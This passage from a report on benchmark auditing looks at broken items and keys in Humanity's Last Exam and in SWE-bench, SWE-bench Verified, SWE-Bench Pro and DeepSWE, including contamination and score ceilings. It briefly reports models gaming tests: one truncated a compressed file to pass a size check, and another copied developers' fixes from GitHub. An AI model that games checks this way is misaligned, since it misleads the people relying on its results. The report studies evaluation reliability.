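The best of these models scores twice as high as the worst on the unchanged items, but their scores are nearly equal on the repaired items, where Grok does far better than on the rest of the exam. One explanation is that some fairly easy questions passed the failure screen because their keys were wrong, and most models get them right once the keys are corrected. That would suggest the repairs are right.

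A more worrying explanation is that the models influenced the new keys. Experts made the final decisions, but they could see the models' answers. If they leaned towards the answer most models gave, scores on the repaired items would rise and bunch together in this way. The unchanged group also contains the uncertain items, which may lower its scores. Outside experts could test how much each of these matters by solving a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

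The revisions left the order of the models essentially the same. The gap between Gemini and Grok shrank slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2, because Grok gained more, although the simple formula for broken items suggests that repairs should widen the gaps between models. The exam's makers had reported that models were often confident when they were wrong. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 45 to 36 on the full text-only set. If the new keys are correct, some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the old keys marked wrong.

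The Qwen group sells models that people compare on this exam, so it has an interest in the outcome. The results show no obvious favouritism: Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, near the lower end of the range. But the paper reports some numbers carelessly. Its text gives that gain as 8.92 points, and gives DeepSeek's as 10.79 where the table has 11.50. The table also lists identical scores for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 on both original sets, which looks like a copying error. None of this changes the estimate of 26% much, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

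### Dropping, repairing or marking items uncertain

FutureHouse dropped doubtful items from its vetted set. Dropping items is quick and can't introduce new mistakes into the questions, but it makes the set smaller and changes its mix of questions. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 2 points on 2,500 items, and nearly 4 points on the 668 items that Zhai and colleagues kept unchanged. The remaining items may also be easier, since auditors can more easily confirm an answer that they and the models can reach.

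Repairing questions keeps more of the exam, but the new version needs as much checking as the old one did. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave three language models questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and asked them to fix a list of writing faults in each question. The share of questions with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

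*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) points out that software counted those new faults and no expert confirmed them. Most of the rules also concern clarity and style, so an item that breaks one can still be sound. Other revisions have done more serious damage. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU for which models wrote additional wrong options. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One such question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The key is "zero", but "does not change" is among the options marked wrong.

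A repaired question can also be well written but no longer test the intended content. Moore and Diana describe a trial by Firoozi and colleagues in which software and GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts found that 17 of the revised questions had no writing faults, but only 14 still tested the intended content. In another study they review, by Iembo and colleagues, four of the study's authors preferred the revised versions of 36 questions, while ten outside reviewers saw no significant overall difference. The four authors had also practised using the rating scale, so their preference may not reflect bias. The difference is still a good argument for having outsiders approve repairs, but in HLE-Verified the team's own experts made the final decision.

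Marking an item uncertain avoids a decision that nobody can justify yet, but it makes a model's score less definite. If a model passes 60% of the 1,811 items that HLE-Verified certifies, its score on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 43% to 71%, depending on the uncertain items. Leaving those out gives a single score but changes what the exam covers. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle the answers. Engineering, the humanities and the remaining subjects make up 22% of the original exam and probably much less of the certified part.

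For most purposes, it is best to report separate scores for the certified items and the uncertain ones. Repairs make sense when an outsider can check them easily, as with the failed formula. If the dispute is about what the question's author meant, as in the speculative decoding item, it is safer to drop the item or leave it marked as uncertain.

### HLE-Diamond and scores near the ceiling

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses the set to compare models, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Each model gets one attempt per question without tools, and a language model decides whether the answer matches the key. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored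 68%.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on the original exam, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This score isn't comparable with the 68%, because the model, the questions and the access to tools are all different. Scores on the original exam also vary with test conditions and model version. In August 2026, the top result in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* listing was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5.

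If all correct answers are marked wrong on 26% of the original items, the highest score possible through correct work is 74%, and Fable 5.2 already scores that. It would then have to answer essentially every sound question correctly, which is hard to believe. More likely, some of the 26% were never broken, or the model passes some of the broken ones. Earlier models matched the original keys on 8% to 20% of the revised items. If Fable 5.2 matches 20% of them, its accuracy on the sound items is about 93%. If the makers' figure of 15.4% is the true error rate and the model fails all of the broken items, its accuracy is 88%. In either case, the original exam leaves much less room for improvement than a score of 74% suggests.

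A high score could also come from contamination, or from a model with web access finding the published answers. To check, an auditor could take the items where HLE-Verified changed the answer, ask outside experts to confirm which original keys were wrong, and count how often a new model gives the original wrong answer. A model might occasionally do this because it makes the same mistake as the question writer, but if it matches the wrong key on half of these items, it probably had access to the key.

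## Checking coding tasks: SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can edit code to fix real problems in open-source software projects. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each one starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request posted about one of 12 Python projects. A developer then fixed the issue and submitted the fix with new or edited tests.

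OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench grades solutions. The model sees the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fixed version, so they should show whether the model has solved the problem. The others pass on both versions and show whether the model has broken something else. A solution has to pass all of them.

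The developer wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, and a different fix can fail them. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work, but the project's developers decided to phase it out, and the hidden test checks for a warning about this. The warning has to match the developers' exact wording, including the versions in which the setting became obsolete (0.22) and will be removed (0.24). The user's report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers settled the wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

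### The 2024 audit

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, as part of its safety policy. It suspected that impossible tasks were making the models look weaker than they were, so it recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

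Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. Only the worst of the three ratings counted, so one developer could get a task removed. This process flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

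OpenAI called this filtering likely overzealous. A rule this strict exaggerates the error rate, and counting only unanimous verdicts gives a much lower figure. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found 112 removed tasks where all three developers thought that the tests were unfair, the description was clear and nothing else was seriously wrong. That is 6.6% of the 1,699 tasks, but it leaves out every task that also had a vague description. The true error rate is probably between 6.6% and 68.3%.

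OpenAI released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, which allows a rough estimate of how often it passed the removed tasks. If it passed 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived, those tasks account for 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points came from the removed tasks, so it passed about 8% of them (5.5/68.3). Some of the removed tasks were therefore solvable, but GPT-4o was about four times as likely to pass a task that survived.

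The score could also have risen because the audit removed hard tasks along with the impossible ones. OpenAI checked this using the developers' estimates of how long each task would take an experienced engineer if the task had no flaws. A larger share of easy tasks would raise GPT-4o's overall score, but not its score within a difficulty level, such as the 15-minute or one-hour tasks. Scores did rise within the difficulty levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset designed to be easier, scores within each level stayed about the same. These results support OpenAI's explanation, although the check can't distinguish an impossible task from a vague one that a good engineer could still work out.

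### The 2026 re-audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every issue they reported.

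The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. In one case, a developer of the maths library SymPy fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

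The audit was targeted, so the 59.4% applies to the audited tasks, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no correct solution can pass those 82 and the other tasks are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

An earlier report for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), put the error rate much lower, at 5 to 10%. Brand and Denain checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gives about 10%.

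The two estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's engineers found flaws in a larger share of the tasks they reviewed. The choice of tasks explains little of the difference. If the engineers had also judged 35% of their 138 tasks to be flawed, the result would have been 9.7% of the benchmark, within Brand and Denain's range. Brand and Denain say they judged strictly, so the engineers most likely found more flaws because each task had six or more reviewers.

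Both audits skipped the tasks that models usually solve. Aggarwal and Hu covered all 500 by having two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each description and its tests. They flagged a task as unfair only if both models rated its tests as likely to reject some reasonable fix, and 23% of the tasks met this standard. On tasks that people had already classified, the pair caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of about 22%. However, the classified tasks were clear cases, and the pair may be less accurate on borderline ones.

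Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They had Claude loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then re-marked 2,186 failed solutions from 30 leading systems, and 61% of the solutions now passed. Loosening any test lets more solutions through, so they also made Claude loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks then passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks supports the flags, but some of the solutions that now pass may still be wrong.

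The 23% doesn't limit scores to 77%, because a test that rejects some correct solutions may accept others. The 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

### Passing a nearly impossible task

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` in Django, a framework for building websites, but the task description doesn't include that requirement. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1, so it had evidently learned about the fix in training.

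If a model passes such tasks, the same overall score means it solved fewer of the others. For example, if the 31 tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, a model that scored 80.9% and passed those 31 but no other flawed tasks solved about 89% of the remaining 418. A model with the same score that passed none of the 82 solved about 97%.

OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to find out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about it. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many.

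A model can also satisfy an unstated requirement by making the same choice as the developer. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks because their tests required details such as an exact error message or a particular order. People had rated these tasks as fair, and nearly all the leading systems passed them. To tell whether a model remembers a missing detail or infers it, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking for the detail with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can supply an arbitrary name from the issue alone probably remembers it.

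After the re-audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### Wrong solutions that pass

The re-audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, but the tests also accepted some wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected about 20% of these. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

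Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, rejected only 7.6% of the passing solutions they checked on the same benchmark. They tested a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but they also used stricter criteria for rejection. A new test counted only if it checked something the task description requires, the developer's original fix passed it, and a second AI agent confirmed it was fair.

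A team that strengthens a weak test can end up adding a hidden requirement, which is the fault that OpenAI's reviewers had been trying to remove. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a Django issue asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. Their new test uses a number as the password, and 25 solutions that passed the original tests fail it because they don't convert the number to text. Engineers might disagree about whether this is a bug or something the issue never asked for.

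### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. It has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and solutions often change several files. To make the tasks fairer, people added a list of requirements to each description. According to Scale Labs, the best models at launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 23%, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%.

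OpenAI audited the public tasks in July 2026 and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents made several passes, running the tests and inspecting the surrounding code, which often settles questions that the task description leaves open. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

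Some faults are tiny. In one OpenLibrary task, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The two reviews differed most on how often overly weak tests were the main fault. The engineers chose this fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review chose it for 4.1%.

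Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so all of them count as sound in both percentages. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, and a filter that raises so few false alarms has probably missed some broken tasks.

Other audits checked the whole benchmark or a random sample. One independent auditor checked every task and estimated that 15 to 24% were unsolvable, a narrower category than OpenAI's because it leaves out weak tests. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of tasks as having overly strict tests, but their false-alarm rate on Pro couldn't be measured because no Pro tasks were known to be fair. Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, drew 30 tasks at random and had a language model judge the solutions of ten AI systems. The hidden tests rejected 24% of the solutions the model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of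 those it judged wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. These are percentages of solutions rather than tasks, so a few bad tasks among the 30 could account for much of the 24%.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the overall findings of its audit but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't use the audit to correct published scores.

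### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If the tests for 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, no model could score above 70% by following the task instructions. A model that scored 80.3% would have had to pass at least a third of the broken tasks (10.3/30), even if it solved all the others.

Weak tests explain some of these passes. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks are sound, and weak tests are the main flaw in another 9.4%. A model that passed every task in both groups would score 75.3%. The agent-assisted review's figures give 76.7%. Some models must therefore also have passed tasks with misleading descriptions or unstated requirements.

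Models could make up the difference by guessing well on broken tasks. The leading systems passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged on SWE-bench Verified. If a model did equally well on the other broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, it would gain another 7.7 points and could reach 83%. But the models may have remembered some of the tasks in that 31%.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model also copied the developers' solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114, or 16% of the benchmark. They don't say whether this was the model that scored 80.3%. Memorisation may also have raised scores. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

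### Scale AI's repairs

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, released their revised version in October 2026. They changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The 480 changed or discarded tasks are 66% of the original benchmark, but this is not an error rate, because some of the changes didn't fix a defect in the task. In 223 tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection, and another 15 were reworded without fixing a defect. Unstated requirements, the fault that OpenAI's audits had emphasised, were the main problem in 141 tasks, or 19% of the original benchmark.

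When the tests required something that the description left out, the engineers added it to the description without changing the tests. In one task, the tests require an application's name to be "Sample", but a model that followed the original instructions would report "Sample.app". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ending. No system had solved the task before this repair, and all five that the team compared solved it afterwards. If adding a requirement would have given away the solution, the team discarded the task.

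A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then tried to solve each corrected task from the new text. The team kept the correction only if that engineer's code passed. This is a stronger check than the one on HLE-Verified, where that project's own experts approved the repairs.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks, and at least one system solved each of them, so none is impossible. But some of the passing solutions may be incomplete. The team discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for only one task. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Yao and colleagues found that 29.2% of the passing solutions violated a requirement in the task description. The share may be lower in the revised version, but removing 33 tasks is unlikely to have solved the problem. The solutions are also still public, and although blocking the internet during the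 test prevents a model from copying them, it may have learned them in training.

### DeepSWE and private benchmarks

OpenAI did not name a successor to SWE-Bench Pro but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. Datacurve's DeepSWE is one such benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, and its hand-written graders check the code's behavior rather than its implementation. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

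The evidence about DeepSWE's graders conflicts. Datacurve found that the graders accepted only 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. Yao and colleagues found that 43.5% of the passing solutions violated a requirement. Removing those solutions would cut the overall pass rate from 45.7% to 25.8%.

Datacurve had a language model judge whether each solution solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues searched each solution for any requirement it broke. Some of the solutions they caught had cheated. When one task required a compressed file to be smaller than another, the model cut the end off the file, which made it unreadable. Another solution failed only when a program assigned a list to a reversed version of itself, a case that many engineers would not think to test. Both failures count equally towards the 43.5%. A simplified version of the method, which reused tests written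 for one solution on others, agreed with the full version on only about half of the solutions it rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, so people can dispute what even a task written from scratch requires.

AI companies also report scores on private benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, but according to Ganhotra, the company disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them. Keeping tasks private makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from looking for broken tasks.
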